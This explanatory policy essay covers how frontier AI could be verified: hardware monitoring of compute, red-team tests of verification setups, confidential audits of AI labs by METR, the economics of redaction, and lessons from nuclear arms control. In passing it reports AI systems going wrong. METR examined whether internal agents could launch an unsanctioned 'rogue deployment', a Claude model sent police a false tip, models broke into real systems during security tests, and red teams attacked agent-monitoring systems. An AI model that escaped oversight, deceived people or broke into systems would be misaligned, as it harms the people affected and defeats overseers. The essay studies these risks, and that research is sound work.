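Amodo Design has also published a status report that grades the engineering work Plan A's monitoring would need. *Fides*, an open-source software project based on that report, lists many of the grades, and Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* adds others. The totals in *Fides* come to 18 for what it calls 17 workstreams, so the individual grades are a safer guide:

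| Grade | Work |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation methods; ways to cope with answers that do not repeat exactly |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not started | Reproducible model software; reproducible network traffic; new types of tap and bandwidth limits; red-teaming of recomputation |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; detection of side-channel signals |

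Researchers have made more progress on the methods they can develop in software than on installing and protecting those methods in a real building. A state would probably attack the physical installation, because it does not need to defeat a recomputation method if it can tamper with the server that runs it or route a cable around the tap.

In one *Fides* run, a simulated device slipped a training step into its ordinary work, and the verifier caught it in the third of 15 rounds. Each round had about a 46% chance of exposing the step, so ten rounds would expose it more than 99% of the time. The demonstration confirms that the software samples correctly. It gives no evidence that records from real chips would be complete, because the project generated the activity records itself. The project also supplied both the attack and the defence, and it describes its method for telling training from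 ordinary use as not robust against adversaries.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has begun to arrange stronger tests. It operates a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, with a government-funded red team. The red team has technical authority over the test plan, so the company cannot choose only attacks that its equipment can withstand. The team also publishes its results, including negative ones. The company wants to find out which combinations of evidence, such as power readings, network records and recomputation, withstand attack and at what cost.

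No independent red team has yet reported a test of the memory wipes, Amodo Design's taps and recomputation pilot, or the proposed side-channel defences. If five people with remote access tried for a month to deceive a tap and failed, that would be modest evidence that the tap could resist a company's staff, but almost no evidence that it could resist a state that can rebuild the servers and dig under the floor. A test for a treaty would have to give the red team control of the building and time to alter the hardware before the verifier's equipment arrives.

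## The record of real audits: claims that rest on confidential evidence

Human review is further along than hardware verification. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has read unredacted safety reports, questioned company staff and, since October 2026, worked inside Anthropic with much the same access as an employee. There is still an audit gap between the access such reviewers get and the access they need to verify a claim. The public usually receives the reviewers' verdict with only part of the evidence, which adds a second gap.

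### Who may see what

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. The law does not require an outside audit, though companies must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

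New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any US state.

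European officials can see much more than the public can. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their unredacted safety frameworks and a report on each of their riskiest models. They publish summaries only where this helps to manage the risk, and may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They are also expected to have outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, but officials must keep what they learn confidential.

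Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026; "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

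The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan reports that each company has now agreed to hire its auditor by the end of 2026, but there is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could therefore meet its deadline with an auditor who has not started work. The companies' minimum standards for safety controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so an auditor who started promptly might have no standard to audit against.

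### A test with secret rules

The US government has also written a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models before release, but the public cannot read it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework was ready by 1 August 2026, but that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy then sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objects that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get early access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

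In October the government told the group that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold them all. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government argues that disclosing the classified material could cause grave damage to national security, and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

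Keeping test questions secret can make a test better, since nobody can prepare for them, but here the pass mark, the list of models that need testing and the consequences of failing are secret too. If the White House announced that a model had passed, outsiders could not say exactly what was being claimed, let alone identify the claim's assumptions or its chance of error. Yet large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

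### METR's reviews

METR published five reviews of company risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Updates*. All five concerned Anthropic, so this record mostly describes one company that was willing to let reviewers in.

The first covered a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage work. METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts, and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic acknowledged that some points had become clear only because METR asked, and that the review had sped up some changes in its practices.

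METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) comments on those redactions and finds that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places to be stronger.

A sharper disagreement followed in May 2026, when METR (2026) disputed that Anthropic's February report supported its conclusion about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

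That report relied on evidence that Anthropic had left out, so METR had no specific redactions to judge. METR also did not review whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. A rule about redactions can fail to cover this kind of secrecy, because a company has nothing to redact if it never writes the sensitive evidence into its report.

METR's widest review, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

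The terms of these reviews have varied considerably. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked from a single document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Two weeks later, METR drew on far more material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

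| Review | What METR saw | The companies' power over publication | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private answers | Could redact their own information or leave silently; could not block the report | Some supporting detail removed |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
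| Research speed-up, November 2026 | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

A review with fewer redactions is not necessarily better. The October review had none partly because the reviewers had seen so little, while the November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction because METR had seen material sensitive enough to withhold.

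Anthropic said those redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. Readers can see METR's interpretation but not the evidence they would need to test another.

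In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public and private versions differed partly in wording. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate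 but left out the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could know about the omission.

### Relying on the company's answers

A METR employee who helped run the four-company review wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to the risk it was investigating. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers before METR received them. A friend of the employee compared this process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

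Confidentiality also limited whom the reviewers could consult. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. Once the companies had finished their redactions and the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations the group had missed. Secrecy therefore made the review worse, as well as harder for outsiders to check.

A company can also give a wrong answer in good faith. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police treated it as spam but called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). If a reviewer had asked in August whether any model had contacted the police, Anthropic might have sincerely answered no. The reporting deadlines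 in California and New York would not have helped, because they start only when a company learns of an incident. A tip that ended up in a spam folder would probably not count as a critical safety incident either.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the same company found an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safeguards and revised a past assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. No questionnaire could have uncovered the gap while the people answering did not know about it.

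Preparing evidence for an outsider sometimes uncovers cases that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in in the missing set. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

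Under the terms announced in October 2026, METR depends less on prepared answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, though Anthropic may still require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions.

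### Independence beyond money

Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but METR's account of the four-company review shows another form of dependence. METR needs good relationships with the companies because they can refuse to take part next time. METR says this influenced its decisions to offer the silent exit, to object to relatively few redactions, and to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. For the same reason, it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the risk.

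METR stands by its conclusions, and a less honest reviewer would not have published this list. But the list describes pressures that a financial test would not detect. An auditor would be in a stronger position if the law required the company to admit it and the company could not replace it with a friendlier one each year.

It also matters who decides whether a review happens. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway. The report also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment, according to the contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Claude may well find mistakes in the argument, but it is about as closely connected to the subject as a reviewer can be.

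### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a system is 90% likely to be safe before any review, and the reviewer clears 95% of safe systems. The value of a clean report then depends on how often the reviewer also clears unsafe ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 systems, 900 of them safe, under a strict reviewer who clears 20% of unsafe systems and a lax one who clears 80%.

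| | Strict reviewer | Lax reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Unsafe systems cleared | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a cleared system is safe | 98% | 91% |
| Chance that a rejected system is safe | 36% | 69% |

A clean report from the strict reviewer cuts the reader's doubt from 10% to about 2%, while one from the lax reviewer barely reduces it, even though the two reports could be identical. If readers don't know which reviewer wrote the report and consider the two equally likely, a clean report cuts their doubt to 6%.

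In an open review, readers can partly judge how strict the reviewer was by seeing which tests the reviewer ran, which explanations the reviewer considered and how the reviewer treated awkward results. Redactions hide much of this from readers, but they do not make the reviewer less strict, because the reviewer saw the evidence. A company does more damage when it withholds evidence from the reviewer, since the reviewer is then more likely to clear an unsafe system. A public statement about redactions does not cover withheld evidence, so readers also need to know what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

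A company's veto over publication weakens even a strict reviewer's reports. Suppose a company commissions three independent reviews, each with a 20% chance of clearing an unsafe system, and publishes only a clean one. An unsafe system then has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report, and a reader who sees that report should be 95% confident that the system is safe, rather than 98%. The reader cannot make this correction without knowing how many reviews there were. Letting companies leave the four-company pilot silently creates a similar problem. If a company is missing from the report, METR may never have approached it, or the company may have refused or left after seeing the direction of the questions.

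A second opinion adds less than it seems to if both reviewers read the same file. Two lax reviewers who made their mistakes independently would both clear 64% of unsafe systems, so the second favorable report would raise the reader's confidence that a system is safe from 91% to 93%. If the company left the decisive document out of the file, both reviewers would miss it, and the second report would add nothing.

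### Why silence can be hard to read

Economists have a reason to distrust any company that withholds evidence. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can prove its score at no cost. If they all stayed silent, the public would assume they averaged 50, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The public would then know that the silent ones averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only a company scoring 0 had no reason to publish.

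The argument fails if some companies have a good reason for silence, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose that half the companies, whatever their scores, cannot publish without revealing a legitimate secret. The public cannot tell them from companies hiding low scores. The average score of the silent group is about 41, and a company that can publish will do so only if its score is above that. A company with a score of 20 stays silent, and the public assumes its score is about 41. If only one company in ten had a legitimate secret, the average would be 24, compared with zero if none did.

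Redaction laws affect how many bad scores companies can hide this way. SB 53 accepts four broad reasons for redacting, and a company with poor results can usually find one that fits. The law also requires companies to describe each redaction, which helps a little because a note such as "we removed the size of our training run" is easier to assess than an unexplained redaction.

The theory also assumes that the public knows the company has the evidence. A company that never searched its transcripts would have had no break-ins to report and nothing to redact. If readers punish bad news more than ignorance, companies have a reason not to look. Requiring companies to investigate may therefore matter as much as requiring them to disclose what they find.

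### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The first concern is hard to dispute, because a full account of how a model's safeguards failed could show people how to defeat them.

The second is stronger than it may look. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, evidence of the speed-up may include the methods that caused it, and publishing them would help other developers speed up too. A company may also fear that its staff will write less frankly in internal reports if they expect rivals and journalists to read them, which would leave reviewers with worse evidence.

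Sharing secrets with reviewers creates a security risk because each reviewer is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

The public knows that Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence because Anthropic let METR gather that evidence and disclose its removal. A company that admits no reviewers has no redactions to criticise. If commentators attack only the redactions they can see, they may be unfair to Anthropic, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to admit no reviewers.

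None of these reasons covers everything companies hold back. For example, Anthropic's doubt about whether its research had doubled in speed was public by November, but the company could have published it in August without revealing any method.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to show the evidence to more people who are bound to keep it confidential, such as government officials with security clearance, the EU's AI Office and METR's staff inside Anthropic. They make it more likely that someone will catch a false claim, which may discourage companies from making one. But the public has to trust these reviewers instead of the company, and reviewers who spend months in a company's offices may come to share its outlook. Reviewers also need skill. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well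 as access.

A reviewer's statement on redactions takes little effort to write, and METR has shown that companies will accept one. How useful the statement is depends on its wording. In the four-company review, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. The November assessment was more useful because it listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. Reviewers could also mark which conclusions a reader could reach from the public evidence alone.

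Reviewers could also check redactions at random. The company would first make a cryptographic commitment to the full text. A judge or other cleared person would then open a sample of the hidden passages and report whether each deserved protection. If a report had 200 hidden passages and ten concealed embarrassments instead of secrets, opening 20 at random would expose at least one of the ten 66% of the time. The proposed compute disclosures would similarly include descriptions of randomly chosen projects. But Anthropic's February report would have passed this check, because its missing evidence was never in the text. To catch such omissions, the commitment would also have to cover internal records, such as incident logs and all test results.

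An instrument could report only a yes or no if the evidence were simple enough to measure automatically, as information barriers do in nuclear inspection. Most of the evidence about AI research at Anthropic was too ambiguous for that.

Experts from rival companies would be very good reviewers, because they know how models are really built and would enjoy finding a competitor's mistakes. Planned Obsolescence gives this as an advantage of making all AI research public. But while companies still have secrets, they want to keep them from rivals most of all. Courts have the same problem in patent cases, and often let a rival's outside lawyers and experts read documents that the rival's own employees may not see. An AI regulator could do the same, but few outside experts know the current methods, and many of them hope to work for one of the companies. Rivals may also exaggerate what they find,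 so somebody neutral would have to weigh their objections.

Closed court hearings offer a model for challenging confidential evidence. Since 1997, British courts have used special advocates in cases, at first mainly deportations, where the government relies on secret intelligence. The advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues for the person who may not see it. A special advocate for the public could argue before a regulator that a company's redactions are too broad or that its evidence does not support its conclusion. Unlike METR's reviewers, who try to reach a fair verdict, the advocate would have a duty to argue against the company.

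British practice also shows the drawback of this approach. Once advocates have read the secret evidence, they usually need permission to discuss the case with the person they represent, who might be the only one able to explain the evidence. METR's small group of reviewers had a similar problem when it could not consult outside scientists. In a 2009 case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords ruled that a suspect must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The equivalent for AI would be a public summary detailed enough for outside experts to suggest questions for the advocate to put to the company.

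Governments could apply the same principle to their own tests. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that the US centre for AI standards publish one set of evaluations alongside its classified ones. Taylor, who set up the centre, answers the objection that publication helps evaders by pointing to cryptography, where the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison is imperfect because a good cipher stays secure after publication, whereas a test loses value once developers can train their models on its questions. The government could still keep the questions secret and publish the methods, the pass marks and the consequences of failing, which would be enough for outsiders to know what a pass means.

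Publishing the evidence after a delay would remove some of the conflict, since commercial secrets lose their value over time. Details of a training method that are worth a great deal this year may be worth very little in two years. Delayed publication would come too late to stop the release of the model under review, and some information, such as how to make a weapon, should never be published. But reviewers who knew that outsiders would eventually read the evidence would have more reason to be careful, and companies would have more reason to redact honestly.

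Delayed publication would also let outsiders compare old verdicts with the evidence and begin to estimate how strict each reviewer had been. This would be slow. If a reviewer had examined five unsafe systems and rejected all five, outsiders could be 95% confident only that the reviewer clears fewer than 45% of unsafe systems, and unsafe systems may be too rare to provide many more examples.

A regulator could get an answer sooner by testing the reviewers as researchers test auditors of models. METR has already tested companies in this way. Its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and later did the same at OpenAI. To test a reviewer, the regulator would prepare realistic company files, hide a serious problem in some of them, and count how often the reviewer cleared those files. It could publish the score without revealing any real company's secrets,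 giving readers of a redacted report an estimate of how often the reviewer misses a serious problem.

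## Case histories: nuclear inspection and how much detection is enough

Nuclear inspectors have worked around secrets for decades, so designers of AI agreements often borrow from them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that these designers tend not to distinguish between two practices that nuclear specialists keep separate.

Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and tries to notice promptly if anyone diverts enough material for a weapon. Arms control verification operates between states that may keep their weapons but have agreed to limit them or to stop testing them. The parties negotiate the checks for each treaty. The checks under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) were extremely intrusive, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a worldwide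 network of remote sensors.

The IAEA's long record of access to civilian reactors is weak evidence that rival governments would admit each other's inspectors to their most valuable data centres. That record comes from safeguards, which resemble a rule that commercial data centres must report their training runs. A pact in which the United States and China inspect each other more closely resembles arms control.

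### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would spy.

The two sides spent years haggling over the number of visits. In August 1960 the Americans suggested 20 a year and the Soviets three, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. Two informal conversations in 1962, held without an interpreter, left Soviet officials believing that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four inspections, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote to accept. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Kennedy (1963) had to explain in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*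 that eight to ten was already a large concession.

By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets were offering two or three. In July Khrushchev withdrew the offer, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts. The negotiators took ten days to agree on a narrower treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which could be detected without on-site inspections. Underground testing continued for three more decades.

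*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that neither the three nor the seven came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. An American telegram of 25 February 1963 records that the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov also rejected any scientific basis for the number.

Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors a year, five of which are secret tests. Inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would have a 14% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. A seismologist could improve these estimates by explaining some of the tremors, but could not tell a president whether a 14% chance was enough.

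Daley expects the same quarrel over AI and describes it as a loop. Fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, which raises more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access. Opponents can always find another doubt. For example, Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled a military argument that the Soviets might test weapons behind the moon.

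A later dispute, over how to measure underground nuclear explosions, ended better. It had held up ratification of a 1974 treaty in which the superpowers agreed to limit the size of their underground tests. They settled it with the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. Scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site, in Nevada and near Semipalatinsk, and both teams measured the same explosions. The superpowers ratified the treaty in 1990.

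The experiments answered a politically important technical question, but they needed political permission. *Joint Verification Experiment*, an account by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes that permission to the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists.

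### Soon enough to respond

According to Woolf's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), American officials have considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. They have not usually demanded certainty. Arms Control Today reported that the George W. Bush administration required detection early enough to reverse the violation or deny the violator its benefits.

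Two Soviet cases show what the standard tolerates. A large radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Hafemeister notes that it was not militarily significant. In 1990 the United States discovered that Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany had SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union had agreed to eliminate. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) uses the case to show that an obligation can seem clear to its negotiators but prove unclear later, since none of the three countries had joined the treaty. Monitoring had missed the missiles for years, but a few of them could not upset a balance that rested on thousands of warheads.

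An AI treaty would need its own definition of a significant violation and its own deadline for detecting one. If a secret training run takes three months and a government needs two months to organise a response, inspectors have about one month to find it. Daley points out that detection after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

The wording of a treaty can make the inspectors' job easier. Woolf describes "collateral constraints", extra rules that make cheating more conspicuous, such as a requirement to keep all weapons the treaty limits at named sites. A similar rule for AI might require every large cluster to be at a declared address. An inspector who found one elsewhere would have found a violation without working out what the chips had been doing.

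### When cheating does not pay

How much detection deters a cheat depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that inspectors catch a violation. A state that cheats gains G if they miss it and loses L if they catch it, both compared with what it would have had by complying. On average it can expect

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative when p(G + L) > G, so a state that maximises its expected gain will comply if p > G/(G + L). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition in different notation.

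The table applies it to the invented tremors, with their 14% and 31% chances of detection.

| Gain if missed (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | Over 10% | Enough | Enough |
| 20 | 80 | Over 20% | Too few | Enough |
| 90 | 10 | Over 90% | Too few | Too few |

Two governments could therefore agree on the seismology and still disagree on the number of inspections, because they differ on how much a secret test would matter.

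The loss L also depends on someone imposing it, and states often fail to act on violations, as Iklé warned. Suppose that only half of detected violations are punished, and that an unpunished cheat keeps its gain. The required probability of detection then doubles, from 10% to 20% in the top row. In the bottom row it would have to reach 180%, so no inspection system could deter the cheat.

False alarms also weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. If a compliant state faces a false accusation with probability α and loses F when accused, the threshold rises to (G + αF)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 90, α = 25% and F = 20, it rises from 10% to 15%.

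Avenhaus also finds that if a state always complied, its inspector would produce only false alarms and would be tempted to stop inspecting, and the state could then cheat safely. The problem disappears if the inspector credibly commits in advance to a fixed programme of checks. A treaty that guarantees annual inspections provides this commitment, but one that leaves them to a busy government's discretion may not.

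### Which row is AI in?

Extra missiles add little to an arsenal of thousands, which is why much of Cold War arms control belonged near the top of the table. Whether AI belongs there depends on what a state could gain from a secret lead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) places AI at the top or above it. It argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, so a state would break an agreement only if it believed another state was doing so. Verification would then need only to provide some initial trust. Daley takes seriously the possibility that a large enough lead would give one country a lasting and decisive advantage. In that case, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring, and a follower who expects to overtake it has a strong reason to cheat.

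*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives numbers for a middle position. It values victory in an AI race at no more than 1.5, assumes at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and concludes that a state would need odds of about three to one of winning before defection made sense. That conclusion follows if cooperation is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. A defector who was sure to win would expect 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so G is 0.35 and L is 1. A 26% chance of detection is then enough to deter defection, provided that detection turns victory into defeat.

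*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gets a similar figure, about 32%, from a model that includes time. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, and the project needs w months to succeed, they catch it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). In the paper's example, discovery takes 31 months on average, so a 32% chance of catching the project in time implies that it needs about a year.

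But a project that someone did start would still succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, inspectors would have to find such projects within four months on average. A government that trusts its rival to calculate as the model assumes could accept the slower system. One that fears a reckless rival or an irreversible disaster would want the faster one. Faster monitoring also costs more, and *Agreements Have a Clock* shows that the cost can exceed what a state gains from the agreement, in which case the state will not join.

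In the same model, technical progress could weaken a treaty. If better algorithms cut the secret project from twelve months to six, the original monitoring would have only an 18% chance of detecting it.

Different violations may also belong in different rows. A company that slightly exceeds a training limit gains little, so random sampling of its records and a large fine could deter it. A 90% chance of detection may not deter a state that believes a hidden project would make it dominant. Deterrence depends on the cheat's own estimates of G and L, which an inspector cannot measure.

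### Checking a weapon without seeing it

Khrushchev's fear of spying had some basis, because the evidence of compliance often contains military secrets. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass, gives the example of the radio signals that missiles send during test flights. American analysts needed them to work out how heavy a load a missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty limited. The signals also helped to show the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The two sides agreed to allow encryption of the signals except where it impeded verification, and then quarrelled over when it did.

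Verifying that a state has dismantled a warhead is harder still, because the warhead's design is among the state's most closely guarded secrets. An information barrier is a measuring device that hides its readings and shows only a green or red light. It might test whether a sealed container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector must trust that the host has not rigged the light, and the host must trust that the device does not store or transmit the readings.

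Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped their real roles, with Norway playing the state with nuclear weapons and Britain playing the inspector. The "warhead" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, which let both sides practise the whole procedure without risking a real secret. They also developed an information barrier together, because neither side could be expected to trust a device the other had built alone.

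Even an accurate green light may prove little, because a host could put the right amount of plutonium in a dummy and keep the real warhead. Comparing the item with a genuine warhead would be more convincing, but an ordinary comparison requires a record of the genuine warhead, and that record is secret.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol that avoids making such a record. The host places the item between a source of neutrons and a grid of detectors. Dense parts of the item block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of its interior. To prevent this, the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count that cancels the picture. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 450 to another, the host loads the first with 700 and the second with 550. Every detector should then finish at about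 1,000, and the inspector sees a blank image.

A fake that let 400 neutrons through at the first spot would push the total to 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, so the extra 100 would stand out, especially if it appeared at several detectors.

The host might try to load the detectors to suit a fake, so the protocol uses two sets, one for the item and one for a genuine reference warhead, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes where. Half the time, the set loaded for the fake ends up behind the reference warhead, and the mismatch exposes the cheating. A host who cheats this way goes undetected through ten independent rounds less than 0.1% of the time.

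All of this assumes that the reference is genuine. The inspector could choose it at random from missiles on active duty, on the theory that a state would not rely on fakes for its defence. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that the method could distinguish arrangements of small metal cubes, which is far from a test on warheads. Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models rely on a similar assumption, since somebody must still establish that the model in the proof is the one the treaty approved.

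### What red teams did to seals

Inspectors cannot watch every container all the time, so they close each one with a seal that should show whether anyone has opened it. Ansari's argument that AI chips need only leave evidence of tampering depends on someone noticing that evidence.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led for many years by Roger Johnston, tested well over a hundred types of seal, including some in use for nuclear security. They assumed an attacker with practice, time to study samples, and cheap, widely available tools. They found ways to defeat the seals, mostly in minutes, without leaving signs that a normal inspection would catch. Neither expensive nor electronic seals were reliably better.

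When seals failed, it was usually because an intruder had left no mark that an inspector would recognise. Many of the weaknesses had simple remedies, such as training inspectors to recognise a disturbed seal. A treaty on AI hardware would therefore need to test the seal and the inspector together, as the auditing games did with models and their auditors.

### Limits of the comparison

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that AI verification, like nuclear verification, would plausibly have to protect sensitive information, watch companies as well as governments, track equipment with civilian uses and withstand well-resourced adversaries. It also predicts that states will accept only less costly verification for AI, at least while AI security remains a lower priority.

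A more basic difference is that software can be copied. A missile that a state cuts up in front of inspectors is gone, but a company that deletes a model in front of them may still have a copy on a drive in someone's desk. Inspectors can count chips but not models, so a treaty that aimed to reverse a violation would have to require action before the training finished.

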